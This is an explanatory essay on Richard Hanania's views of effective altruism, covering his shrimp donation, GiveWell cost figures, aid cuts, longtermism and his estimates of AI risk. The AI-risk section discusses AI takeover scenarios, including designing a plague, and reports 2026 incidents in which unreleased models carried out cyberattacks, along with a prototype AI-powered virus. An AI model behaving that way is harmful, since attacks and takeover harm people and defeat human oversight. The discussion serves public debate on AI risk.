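# Richard Hanania's views on effective altruism

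## Who Hanania is and what effective altruism means in this debate

Richard Hanania is an American political scientist and newsletter writer who has defended effective altruism but warned that it may ruin itself. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Its supporters pay for mosquito nets in Africa, campaign against cages for hens and try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Hanania is on the political right, and he likes the movement's way of thinking more than its politics.

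### Hanania's career and the "Hoste" writings

Hanania earned a law degree from the University of Chicago in 2013 and a doctorate in political science from UCLA in 2018. He is president of the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, a think tank he founded in 2020. In *The Origins of Woke* (2023), he uses "woke" to mean progressive views on race, sex and gender and the institutional rules that follow from them, and he traces those rules to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later court decisions and executive orders. His campaign against diversity programmes influenced Republican policy-makers. He has since fallen out with much of the American right. In 2025 he wrote that voting for Donald Trump had been a mistake, and in *Kakistocracy* (2026) he argues that populist movements, because they reject expertise, hand power to corrupt and incompetent leaders. He says he is still right-wing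 on most policy questions.

EA is a side subject for Hanania. None of the six essays that his newsletter listed as its most popular in spring 2026 was about it. Sankey (2026) interviewed him for the magazine Quillette's podcast in *Richard Hanania*, which was advertised as covering populism, elites, immigration, housing and falling fertility. His views on EA therefore have to be drawn from a handful of texts, and their interpretation depends heavily on the wording of each.

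In August 2023 the journalist Christopher Mathias reported in HuffPost that Hanania had written for far-right and white supremacist publications between 2008 and the early 2010s under the name "Richard Hoste". As Hoste he had argued for forcibly sterilising everyone with an IQ below 90, denounced "race-mixing" and called white nationalism "the only hope". Hanania admitted writing the pieces and said he now found many of those beliefs "repulsive". Two years later he told Vox that he had held them sincerely and had grown out of them by about 2012 or 2013.

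Several writers do not believe that Hanania has changed much. Jamelle Bouie of the New York Times wrote that he still made explicitly racist arguments, now under his own name, and Mathias argued in *You don’t have to hand it to Richard Hanania* in August 2026 that his work showed no accountability. On the EA Forum, Ariel Simnegar, a hedge-fund researcher who gives away earnings, called Hanania "pretty racist" and his past views repugnant, but held that EA's causes matter more than political differences and that Hanania's advocacy for them has value. Another user replied, in effect, that people on the forum were persuading themselves to be more charitable towards Hanania than he deserved. Hanania's main essay on EA came out in early 2023, months before the HuffPost report, so its first readers judged it without knowing about Hoste.

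### What effective altruism is, and where its money goes

The usual philosophical starting point for EA is an example Peter Singer published in 1972. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that well-off people have much the same obligation to distant strangers dying of poverty. EA added the question of which kind of help does the most good.

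Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces organised effective altruism (EA) to two small Oxford nonprofits. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asked people to find the most effective charities and pledge a substantial part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, founded two years later and named after the length of an average working life, gave career advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism brought the two together in 2012 and gave the movement its name. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Chappell (2023) uses a standard definition that doesn't specify whom to help or how: EA is the project of "trying to find the best ways of helping others" and then acting on the answer.

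In practice, EA has settled on three areas: global health, animal welfare and existential risk, according to Shortform's *EA, AI, and the End of Work*, a summary of a 2026 podcast with EA co-founder William MacAskill. Global health work means programmes with measurable results in poor countries, such as malaria prevention. Animal welfare work has concentrated on farms, and its best-known successes include campaigns for cage-free eggs. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and most people in EA consider AI the leading one.

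Global health is the easiest of the three to quantify. GiveWell (2026), which researches and recommends charities, directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 reporting year and estimates that this money will save 86,000 lives. That comes to just under $5,000 a life, which matches the figure MacAskill quotes for top charities. Both numbers rest on GiveWell's models, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic.

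The sums are growing fast. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy when Hanania wrote about it, is the grantmaker that works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced on its behalf that it would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's recommendations over three years: $1 billion in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027 for GiveWell's core grants, and $2 billion across 2027 and 2028 for malaria. The 2026 portion is more than twice what GiveWell directed from all its donors in 2025.

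Much of EA's future funding depends on AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated that $40 billion a year in giving depends on those two listings. Coefficient Giving has also promised some of the proceeds from its own AI investments to the oldest of EA's causes, according to *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), an October 2026 announcement by the Against Malaria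 Foundation, which pays for bed nets. This makes the finances of EA's bed-net side and its AI side harder to separate for a reader who wants to keep the first and discard the second.

Public attention has gone almost entirely to AI. In autumn 2026 the US Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and a feud between the Trump White House and the movement followed, as Gyauch-Lewis (2026) reported in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a hostile essay for The New Republic. Trump complained that EA spreads doom about AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, made nearly the opposite charge, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. People at those companies tend to distance themselves from the label. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she does not identify with the term. The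 forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* juxtaposed her remark with the fact that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of EA's best-known grantmakers.

### Rationalism as fewer taboos

In early 2023, Hanania's *Why EA Will Be Anti-Woke or Die* introduced EA through rationalism rather than charity, describing it as the "politics-facing outgrowth" of rationalism, the online intellectual community close to the movement. Since nobody claims to be irrational, Hanania explains what distinguishes rationalists. He argues that most people exempt certain subjects from reasoning and are partly aware that they do. A rationalist, by his definition, believes that fewer topics in politics, morality and science should count as "taboo or sacred and not subject to cost-benefit analysis".

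The definition rests on a claim about how other people reason. Hanania thinks most people are already utilitarians until something they hold sacred comes into play. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. An evangelical Christian will listen to evidence about the capital gains tax but not about the sanctity of life. A committed Zionist may accept a case for zoning reform but never one for trading land for peace. Conservatives, he says, exempt their religious commitments, and liberals exempt race and equity. He adapts a joke from Richard Dawkins, who tells believers that they are atheists about nearly all the gods in history and that he merely goes one god further. In Hanania's version, the rationalist tells ordinary people that they are utilitarians about nearly everything and that he merely applies the same reasoning to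 what they hold sacred.

Hanania's joke supports his point less than he wants it to. Someone who believes in rights can consistently weigh the costs and benefits of a tax rate, where no right is at stake, and refuse to do so for torture, where one is. This needn't mean that the person cares little about taxes. Hanania offers his examples as illustrations and cites no survey or experiment showing that people switch methods for the reason he gives. He also treats "rationalism" and "utilitarianism" as almost the same word, although rationalism as he defines it is weaker. It requires that subjects be open to cost-benefit analysis, but other considerations can still outweigh the result. He partly concedes this when he says that rationalists sometimes appeal to things like human dignity and are at least upfront about it.

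His definition is also quite different from the one Chappell uses. Chappell looks at whether people try to help well, while Hanania looks at how many questions they are willing to ask, and he will judge the movement by that standard. A devout Catholic could give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities, choose them on the best evidence, and still believe that some acts are wrong whatever good they bring. That person would be an effective altruist in Chappell's sense but a poor rationalist in Hanania's.

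### The kidney market

Hanania's longest example is the sale of organs. He calls the utilitarian case for it "clear and straightforward" and does not spell it out, but it is easy to reconstruct. A healthy person can usually live with one kidney, patients with kidney failure die because they can't get one, and payment would attract more donors. The patient gains years of life, and the seller gets money he or she values more than the kidney.

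The standard objection to a market in kidneys is that it would exploit the poor. It might widen inequality, because most sellers would be poor, and it might lead poor people to do something they would otherwise never do. Hanania replies that poor people also take jobs they would not take if they were rich, and in those jobs they sell time they cannot get back. If need makes selling a kidney illegitimate, it should make wage labour illegitimate too. Communists accept that conclusion. Most other people think that a poor person with some choice is better off than one with none. He says they abandon this principle and "start talking like Marxists" only when a practice disgusts them.

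He argues that the real objection is disgust, which fades with familiarity, as he says it did for IVF and surrogacy. He concludes that a sensible society should "push through" until people get used to what disgusts them.

The comparison with wage labour seriously weakens the plain objection, because anyone who objects has to explain what makes kidneys different. One can answer that surgery is irreversible, that its risks may show up decades later, and that a person deep in debt may judge them badly. People also accept limits on work. Most people who are not Communists support safety rules and minimum wages, and almost nobody thinks people should be able to sell themselves into slavery. So one can accept the labour market and still want to ban some bargains without relying on Marxism. Hanania has a fair answer to part of this, which is that surgical risk and bad judgement are costs, and anyone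 who raises them has begun the cost-benefit analysis he was asking for. But that answer does not work against someone who thinks selling body parts is degrading even when everyone gains. Against that view he has only the claim about disgust, which is a weak argument because people get used to bad practices as well as good ones. Surrogacy is also a poor example of a settled question, since commercial surrogacy is still illegal in much of Europe.

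The example clearly shows his temperament. He expects most moral intuitions about what other people do with their bodies to be wrong, and he admires a community where people can say so with few repercussions.

### A sympathetic critic, and the summary to test

This is why Hanania criticises EA as someone who wants it to succeed. He recounts a conversation with a friend in which he was "much more friendly" to the movement, until he realised they were discussing different things. The friend seemed to know many of the people involved in the San Francisco Bay Area, while Hanania had mostly read the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He notes that all three are willing to offend and have faced attempts to drive them out of respectable company. When he later read the movement's forums, he thought some of the material was very good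 and some was worrying. That worry grew into his prediction that identity politics would take over EA unless the movement fought back.

So Hanania's liking for EA began with the way three unusual writers argued, and had little to do with malaria nets. This doesn't fit well with the common summary that he praises the charity and rejects the longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Many critics do divide the movement this way. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* describes a movement that advertised itself as helping the global poor but then focused on AI doom, and a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis separates an admirable everyday EA from its stranger parts.

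It is less obvious that Hanania belongs with them. One of the three writers who won him over is Bostrom, whom he credits with doing more than anyone else to alert the world to the danger that AI might destroy humanity. And when he imagines an EA that no longer conflicts with liberal opinion and debates only "the best way to address global poverty", he calls it "fine" but "of extremely limited ambitions". He probably would not have written that in 2023 if he had thought the charity was the good part of EA and the rest a mistake. He may have adopted that view since, and the first evidence to examine is his 2024 donation to a shrimp-welfare charity.

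## Charity for poor people and for animals

### A thousand dollars for shrimp

In November 2024 Hanania gave $1,000 to the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that tries to make the lives and deaths of farmed shrimp less painful. He announced the gift in *I Am Paying Reparations to the Shrimp*, a short and partly comic post, and asked his readers to give too. This is his clearest act of support for an EA cause. He got the idea from the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who often writes about EA causes under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog.

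Farms kill about 440 billion shrimp a year, more than all other farmed animals combined, according to a Shrimp Welfare Project estimate in Reboot's *Who Cares About the Shrimp*. Workers commonly tip the shrimp onto ice, where they freeze and suffocate over about 20 minutes, as Bentham's Bulldog describes in *The Case For Giving To The Shrimp Welfare Project*. Some producers leave them in the open air instead, where they can take up to an hour to die. The Shrimp Welfare Project gets companies to stun shrimp before slaughter so that they die unconscious. It also asks companies to stop crushing the eyes of breeding females. Farmers do this to make them spawn sooner, because a gland in the eyestalk holds back egg-laying.

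Hanania uses the article's estimate that a dollar spares about 1,500 shrimp a painful death each year, so his $1,000 gift would spare 1.5 million in the first year. He guesses that he eats 40 shrimp a week, or 2,080 a year. Sparing that many would cost about $1.40 a year, so $1,000 would cover roughly 720 years.

"Saving" a shrimp here means stunning it, which changes how it dies but not when it dies or whether it is eaten. Stunning one shrimp doesn't fully make up for Hanania eating another, because the one he eats also had to live on a farm. But if he keeps up his habit for another 50 years, he will eat 104,000 shrimp, and one year of stunning would outweigh all of them as long as a painless death removes at least 7% of the harm that farming does to a shrimp.

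### Whether paying makes up for eating

Hanania eats meat, but he says every ethical argument for veganism is correct. In *Eating Animals and the Virtues of Honesty*, he adds that he has thought so since he was a teenager. He was once a vegetarian for a few months. Adelstein argues that people would be outraged if someone gassed pigs because he enjoyed their squeals or their smell, and that enjoying their taste is no better a reason. This argument stays with Hanania, and he has no answer to it. He eats meat because he likes it, wants a lean, high-protein diet, and finds it easier to do wrong when almost everyone else does it too. He thinks he wouldn't eat meat if nobody else did.

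"Pure utilitarianism strikes me as madness," Hanania writes, because it would always require him to do more. For example, he could give up shrimp, eat something cheaper and donate the savings to help more shrimp. But he thinks it would be just as mad to reject the arguments against torturing animals because they are depressing. So he settles for donating a thousand dollars once in a while.

This compromise treats two different demands as one. Utilitarianism is exhausting because it requires people to keep giving until they have little left. The case against eating shrimp only requires them to stop paying for suffering they could easily avoid, and plenty of people who reject utilitarianism accept that. In *Day 4*, part of a dialogue by the philosopher Michael Huemer, the vegan character asks people to give up only "a little pleasure" at meals, because it is wrong to inflict suffering for no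 good reason. Bentham's Bulldog, in *The Virtue Ethics Case For Shrimp Welfare*, argues that people don't need utilitarianism to care about shrimp in agony, just as they don't need it to object to stabbing people in the eye. If they are right, Hanania can refuse limitless giving, but that doesn't justify eating shrimp.

Offsetting, or paying to prevent harm elsewhere to make up for harm one keeps causing, works better for some harms than for others. An airline passenger who pays to keep as much carbon dioxide out of the air as the flight emits may leave nobody worse off, because the source of the gas makes no difference. But the shrimp that Hanania eats still die on ice, and the money he gives helps different shrimp. Similarly, a man who beats his dog and pays a vet to treat a thousand other dogs has done a great deal of good but still has no excuse for the beating.

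Someone who cares only about outcomes will reply that the thousand dogs matter more. By Hanania's numbers, giving up a shrimp habit like his spares 2,080 animals a year, while his donation helps 1.5 million. That is a strong reason to donate, but it doesn't justify eating shrimp, since he could donate and also stop eating them. His claim that he and the shrimp are "now more than even" is therefore too generous to himself, even allowing for the joke. He partly sees this problem, since he wonders whether he owes a debt to each species separately or to animals as a whole, and thinks he should probably do something for the chickens he eats.

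Hanania gave the $1,000 partly to feel better, but the gift was still altruistic by the movement's own standards. When William MacAskill explained the name "effective altruism", he wrote that by altruism he meant improving the lives of others, with or without sacrifice. The philosopher Leif Wenar objected that a totally selfish person could then count as an altruist. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* answers that MacAskill was only explaining how he used the word in the movement's name.

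Offsetting has since attracted a wider audience. In August 2025, *You feel guilty about eating meat. Can a donation fix your dilemma?* (2025) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had promised $250,000 to FarmKind, which funds charities that oppose factory farming, if his listeners gave the same amount; they gave more. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog worried that shrimp donations would ease people's guilt about eating shrimp. Another imagined a burger restaurant with a donation box on every table, where customers who normally pay $2 extra for a vegan patty could donate the money instead. At 1,500 shrimp per dollar, that would help 3,000 shrimp.

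Hanania's best answer to the worry about consciences is his argument for honesty. He argues that people who admit that eating meat is wrong will at least welcome lab-grown meat, while those who have convinced themselves that eating meat is natural tend to oppose it. He cites no survey, but the reasoning is plausible. Someone who already concedes the moral point has no stake in keeping factory farms and loses nothing by switching if the substitute tastes as good.

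### Shrimp pain and the figure of 1,500

Nobody knows whether shrimp feel pain, or how much, but this hardly affects whether Hanania's donation makes up for what he owes them. If shrimp feel nothing, he never owed them anything, and the donation did no good. The uncertainty matters more to whether the money should have gone to people instead.

*Rebutting Every Objection To Giving To The Shrimp Welfare Project* argues that even a low probability of intense pain is enough to justify donating. It assumes a 20% chance that shrimp feel such pain, takes an estimate that their pain is 19% as intense as a human's, and divides that estimate by ten to be cautious. It concludes that a dollar still prevents as much agony as giving 76 people painless deaths. That total assumes a dollar reaches about 20,000 shrimp. Hanania's figure of 1,500 makes the total about thirteen times smaller, or about six people,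 though even that would be an extraordinary return on a dollar.

In the virtue-ethics essay, Bentham's Bulldog estimates around 15,000 shrimp per dollar, ten times the figure Hanania used. One possible reason for the gap is that a stunner works for years after the charity has paid for it, so the total depends on how many years one counts. A commenter on *Shrimp Welfare Project's $100B Ambition* questioned how confident anyone can be that the stunners work as intended. A badly set stunner might paralyse a shrimp without making it unconscious.

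The demographer Lyman Stone rejects the whole approach. In *Three More Reasons Shrimp Must Die*, he argues that if animal suffering counts for as much as animal advocates say, we have greatly overstated human progress and should be willing to return to the living standards of some date between 1650 and 1975. He thinks the advocates don't believe this themselves and calls them con men. That doesn't refute their argument, which can be sound even if they don't live by it, and Hanania openly says that he doesn't. But Stone's point about scale is fair, because 440 billion shrimp die each year, and giving each one even a small moral weight can make their suffering outweigh almost anything that happens to people.

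Hanania never says what weight he would use. Saving one child's life costs about $5,000, and the same money would give 7.5 million shrimp an easier death in a single year. In late 2025, FarmKind's shrimp fundraiser included a debate on nearly the same choice, between the Shrimp Welfare Project and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Hanania reports that money goes further on shrimp than on chickens, but he doesn't compare either with people.

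### "Fine", with limited ambitions

Hanania's best-known comment on charity for poor people comes from a 2023 essay, where he says an EA movement that had no conflict with liberal opinion and debated only "technocratic questions" about global poverty would be "fine" but limited in its ambitions. He ends the essay by contrasting a movement that contributes something new to humanity's future with one that is merely "doing a bit of good on the margin".

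This is faint praise, but Hanania accepts that the work does good. His main complaint is that a tamed EA would stop discussing forbidden subjects, so he could consistently want the movement both to fund malaria nets and to argue about those subjects. When it suits him, he also judges charities by the movement's own standard of doing the most good, by which malaria nets do very well. He faults the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for funding criminal justice reform when nobody had reason to think that a charity could do the most good there.

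He also doesn't use the usual right-wing argument against aid, that it makes people dependent when they really need trade and free markets, as Crooked Timber's *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024) summarises it. But none of his three essays on EA and animals mentions GiveWell, malaria nets, GiveDirectly or PEPFAR, the US programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. So the first half of the common summary, that he praises the charity, is well supported for shrimp but barely supported for people.

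### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell's estimates help in judging whether this work amounts to "a bit of good." In December 2025 GiveWell said that it had directed more than $2 billion since it began and expected the money to save over 300,000 lives, which works out to about $6,700 a life. That is higher than the roughly $5,000 for its latest year, partly because some earlier grants were for cash transfers and deworming, which mainly aim to raise incomes.

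GiveWell's largest grant, made with Coefficient Giving, is $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029, at $3 a net. GiveWell thinks other funders would have provided half of these nets anyway, so it counts only the other 46 million. It expects those to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every 690 additional nets, at about $4,100 per life saved.

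The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, tried to reproduce GiveWell's analysis and found several weak points. About a third of the benefit that GiveWell credits to nets comes from the extra money that children protected from malaria will earn as adults. In *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, the institute calls these income effects "suspiciously large", because they imply that nets raise incomes four times as cost-effectively as handing out cash. Correcting most of the problems it found with the malaria figures would cut the estimated benefit by 29%. Even if the whole cut fell on the number of lives saved, the cost of saving a life would rise from $4,500 to about $6,300. The actual increase would be smaller, because some of the corrections affect income, not deaths.

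GiveWell calculated that $4,500 spent in Guinea buys a thousand bed nets, puts 1,431 more people under them and saves one life. In *The life (only) you can save*, the economist Justin Sandefur (2024) asks why governments haven't already saved these lives if it costs so little. Governments may simply be failing, but they may also be leaving the job to charities, in which case some of the people a donor appears to save would have got a net anyway.

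GiveWell sensibly answers this criticism by leaving half of the Congolese nets out of its estimate. But the half is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Congo without the grant. If three-quarters of the nets would have arrived anyway, the cost doubles to about $8,200 per life saved. That would still be very cheap by rich-country standards, so the criticism casts doubt on the precision of GiveWell's figures much more than on the case for giving.

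### The 2025 aid cuts

In 2025 the largest of those governments abruptly stopped paying for much of this work. The Trump administration ended about 83% of the awards from USAID, the main US aid agency, and then dismantled the agency. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, put the immediate loss at around $13 billion. Charities could cover only a small part of it. GiveWell warned that countries would cut malaria prevention to keep treating people who were already ill. It made an emergency grant for three million malaria tests in Nigeria and looked into paying to deliver nets that other funders had already bought.

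Estimates of the deaths vary widely. In *What Happened to Foreign Aid?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the toll so far at between 670,000 and 1.6 million. *The Comprehensive Case Against Trump* projected more than 22 million over 15 years, assuming that US aid saves three million lives a year and that Trump would halve that number. The assumption of a halving now looks too pessimistic, because Kenny and Collinson report that Congress has since budgeted for a programme about the same size as before, although there is no longer an agency to run it.

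Defenders of the cuts dispute that anything on this scale has happened. Six months into the administration's review, the Heritage Foundation's *The PEPFAR Industry Has Launched a Hysterical Campaign Against Accountability* argued that there was no news of thousands dying in the countries PEPFAR serves, and that the programme was full of waste and fraud. The absence of news is poor evidence, because people who lose HIV treatment usually take months or years to die, and the government had stopped publishing the figures that would show these deaths. Charles Kenny, introducing a study by Godbole for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, wrote that PEPFAR had postponed its own reports indefinitely and that the full effect on health "remains opaque". The exact toll is therefore uncertain, but a small one would be very surprising.

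PEPFAR survived in a weaker form. Senate Republicans dropped a proposed $400 million cut to the program in July 2025, according to Fortune's *Trump's push to cut another $9 billion in spending* (2025). Brookings' *The new America First Global Health Strategy could erode years of progress* says the administration has since tied the money to geopolitical bargains, and that some patients are going without treatment as a result.

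*The Comprehensive Case Against Trump* puts foreign aid first among its complaints. It mentions that Hanania regrets voting for Trump but doesn't give his reasons, so it doesn't show that the aid cuts changed his mind.

PEPFAR, one of the most ambitious health programmes any government has attempted, challenges Hanania's view of global poverty as a modest, technocratic cause. Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts that in 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion to treat two million people with HIV, when economists considered the drugs a bad use of money in poor countries. The economists were wrong, partly because the drugs became far cheaper. An official evaluation credits the programme with saving millions of lives, and PEPFAR's own count is 25 million. Hanania wants more subjects opened to cost-benefit analysis, but HIV treatment was already open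 to it, and the analysis gave the wrong answer.

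## Longtermism, AI risk and the FTX collapse

The economists who misjudged HIV treatment in 2003 at least had data on drug prices and death rates. Longtermists apply the same kind of reasoning to people who may live thousands of years from now, with far less to measure.

### The case for the far future

Longtermism starts from the idea that people matter equally whenever they live, just as they matter equally wherever they live. This is hard to reject, since burying poison that will kill a village in 500 years is plainly wrong even though none of the victims has been born. If humanity survives, many more people will live in the future than are alive today, and some of what we do now could decide whether they exist and how well they live. The critic Dave Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, quotes William MacAskill calling future people "the true silent majority". The journalist Dylan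 Matthews wrote in the newsletter Future Perfect that if consequences help to make an act right or wrong, then most of the consequences that count lie hundreds or thousands of years ahead.

At GiveWell's average cost per life, a donor with $1 billion could save about 150,000 people. If the same money instead cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive in expectation (the average result if one could make the same gamble many times), so the health charities would save almost nineteen times as many. But if a trillion future people also count, the expected number rises to about a million, nearly seven times as many as the health charities would save. A trillion is a reasonable guess, because that many people would be born in 10,000 years if the population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived to 80, and our species is already about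 300,000 years old.

Only the decision to count future people changed the answer. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed but no loss to people who are never conceived, because they never exist to miss out. On that view the figure stays at 8,000. But anyone who holds it must accept that if everyone alive today happily chose to have no children, the end of humanity would be no loss. Most people find that hard to believe. They may still think a possible person matters less than a living one, but in this example preventing extinction is still the better choice as long as each possible person counts for at least 15% as much.

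The one-in-a-million figure is much less certain. Someone who thinks $1 billion would cut the risk by one in a million should fund the project to prevent extinction, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk by one in ten million should buy bed nets. No experiment could show which of them is right. Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without nets, but they have only one world to observe. They may not even know whether a project raises or lowers the risk, because research meant to make AI safer can also help companies build more powerful AI sooner. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future.

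One way to avoid both problems is to leave future people out of the argument. According to Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, Scott Alexander worried that "longtermism" might be a worse brand than "existential risk", though not necessarily a worse philosophy. If a catastrophe is likely enough and near enough, people alive today have plenty of reason to prevent it. Counting only them, $1 billion has to cut the risk of extinction by about one in 53,000 to match what GiveWell's recommended charities would achieve with the same money. Whether that is realistic for AI depends largely on how big the danger is, which Hanania has estimated.

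### Hanania on AI as a cause

In about 2017, Hanania began reading Bostrom and other "doomers", his term for people who think AI may well kill everyone. He felt a deep dread, spent a few weeks obsessed with the subject and then went back to his life. By February 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) quoted his first essay on the question, he had started to doubt the doomers. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, he called himself "a complete novice" and said his confidence was pretty low. The title refers to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything into them, including people.

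His main objection is that extra intelligence soon stops helping. A genius has no advantage on very easy problems and little on very hard ones. Hanania doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 would have better ideas about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 120. An AI that wanted to take over the world, he argues, would need an accurate model of it, which it couldn't test without already controlling the world. One of his readers replied that an AI wouldn't need to outwit politicians if it could design a plague.

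Hanania ends the essay by discussing what this means for people's careers. If the doomers are right, he writes, the people who have devoted their lives to the problem should carry on and others should join them. If they are wrong, "we may be misdirecting talent away from where it can be more useful". He doesn't say where that would be.

The essay led to an email discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Hanania then published. Pinker complained that parts of EA had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of filling the galaxy with supercomputers. A reader commented on the post that a real effective altruist would stop speculating about science fiction and put up mosquito nets in Africa. Hanania's view is commonly summarized in similar terms, but he wrote neither remark, although both appear on his website. In his introduction, he wrote only that talking to Pinker and Robin Hanson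 had "shifted my views quite a bit".

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania lists eight reasons why the doomers might be wrong and gives each a probability that he admits he "just made up". He gives 35% to the idea that AI research will stagnate indefinitely, for example, 30% to the idea that alignment (getting an AI to do what people intend) will turn out to be fairly trivial, and 10% to the idea that a very intelligent AI will simply be kind. Any one of the eight would be enough to save us, so he multiplies together the chances that each is false and gets a 12% chance that the doomers are right. He then allows a 40% chance that nothing can be done about it and a 40% chance that politics will get in the way of a solution, and ends up with a 4% chance that AI will wipe us out and that we can do something about it. He thinks a risk of that size justifies working on the problem, and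 he is glad that some people do.

The calculation is loose because multiplying the numbers assumes that the eight reasons are independent. Hanania concedes that one may be part of another and that two more are nearly the same. Dropping the two duplicates raises his 12% to 25%. A reader pointed out that the same method can lead to the opposite conclusion, since survival starts to look unlikely if someone lists enough ways for AI to kill everyone and gives each a small probability. Hanania would presumably reply, as he argues in his essay, that the side with the elaborate story has the burden of proof.

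Even so, his conclusion that people should work on AI risk would hold even if his estimate were much too high. A 4% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 320 million. To do as much good as GiveWell, $1 billion would have to remove about one part in 2,100 of that risk. If his estimate is ten times too high, it would have to remove one part in 210. Nobody knows whether money can do that either, but the target isn't absurd, and the calculation counts only people alive today. Hanania never makes this comparison, but it means that someone can accept all his doubts about doom and still think AI safety is one of the best uses of EA's money.

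Hanania applauds AI doomers who become programmers and look for "narrow technical fixes", but objects to those who lobby for government control of the industry. He expects AI to be a huge benefit if it doesn't destroy us, and he fears that frightened politicians will hold it back indefinitely, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. He suggests that failing to develop more intelligence could itself be an existential risk, because we might stay stupid until a superbug or a nuclear war wipes us out. That argument relies on a concern for the survival of civilisation that he shares with longtermists, though he disagrees with many of them about what threatens it.

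His numbers seem at odds with his dislike of lobbying. He thinks there is a 40% chance that politics will block a solution that exists. Removing that obstacle would raise the share of the danger that people can do something about from 4% to 7%, which makes political work look valuable. He could answer that regulation would do more harm than good, but nuclear power is only one precedent. People fly more than ever even though governments regulate airliners very strictly.

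### Is AI risk still speculative?

Hanania compares stories of AI doom to science fiction, which we can dismiss as a forecast without knowing exactly where each story goes wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, and they argue that no observation could prove such critics wrong. A reader on the EA Forum objected that they were refusing to consider any evidence that wasn't empirical. The objection is reasonable, because we can't wait to observe an extinction before deciding whether to prevent it.

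There is more to observe now than in 2023. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) report in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 on the AI platform Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies hadn't yet released the models involved and were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers at the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs on the infected computers' processors while it works out how to infect more.

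These events count against two of Hanania's eight reasons, since AI research hasn't stagnated and alignment hasn't been trivial. Removing only the reason about stagnation raises his figure from 12% to 19%. But the incidents involved hacking, which is very far from killing everyone. They also provide little evidence about his other reasons, such as the limits of intelligence or the chance that rival AIs will keep each other in check.

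Two writers who influenced Hanania are still arguing over this gap. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", after Pinker had declined a live debate and set out his arguments in his own letter. In November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom. The distinction is useful for judging evidence, because a machine's breaking into a website shows that it is unsafe but not that it could end the world. It matters less to a donor, because testing, containing and monitoring models are sensible precautions against both dangers. Hanania supports this kind of technical work.

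His fear that the doomers would win over powerful politicians looks less well founded, at least in Washington. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration is feuding with EA instead, and that critics call its attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Williams has the opposite worry to Hanania's, that people in EA are too willing to hand the future over to AI and can't be relied on to stop it. Hanania may have changed his mind about some of this, since web searches turn up no essay of his on AI risk from 2024 to 2026.

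### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met MacAskill, who suggested that he earn as much as he could in order to give it away. According to Táíwò and Stein's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, he took the advice, traded securities, worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and later started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. His fortune peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion, and he pledged to give all of it to longtermist causes, according to the EA Forum's page *Sam Bankman-Fried*. The Future Fund, an arm of FTX's charitable foundation, paid for work on the long-term future.

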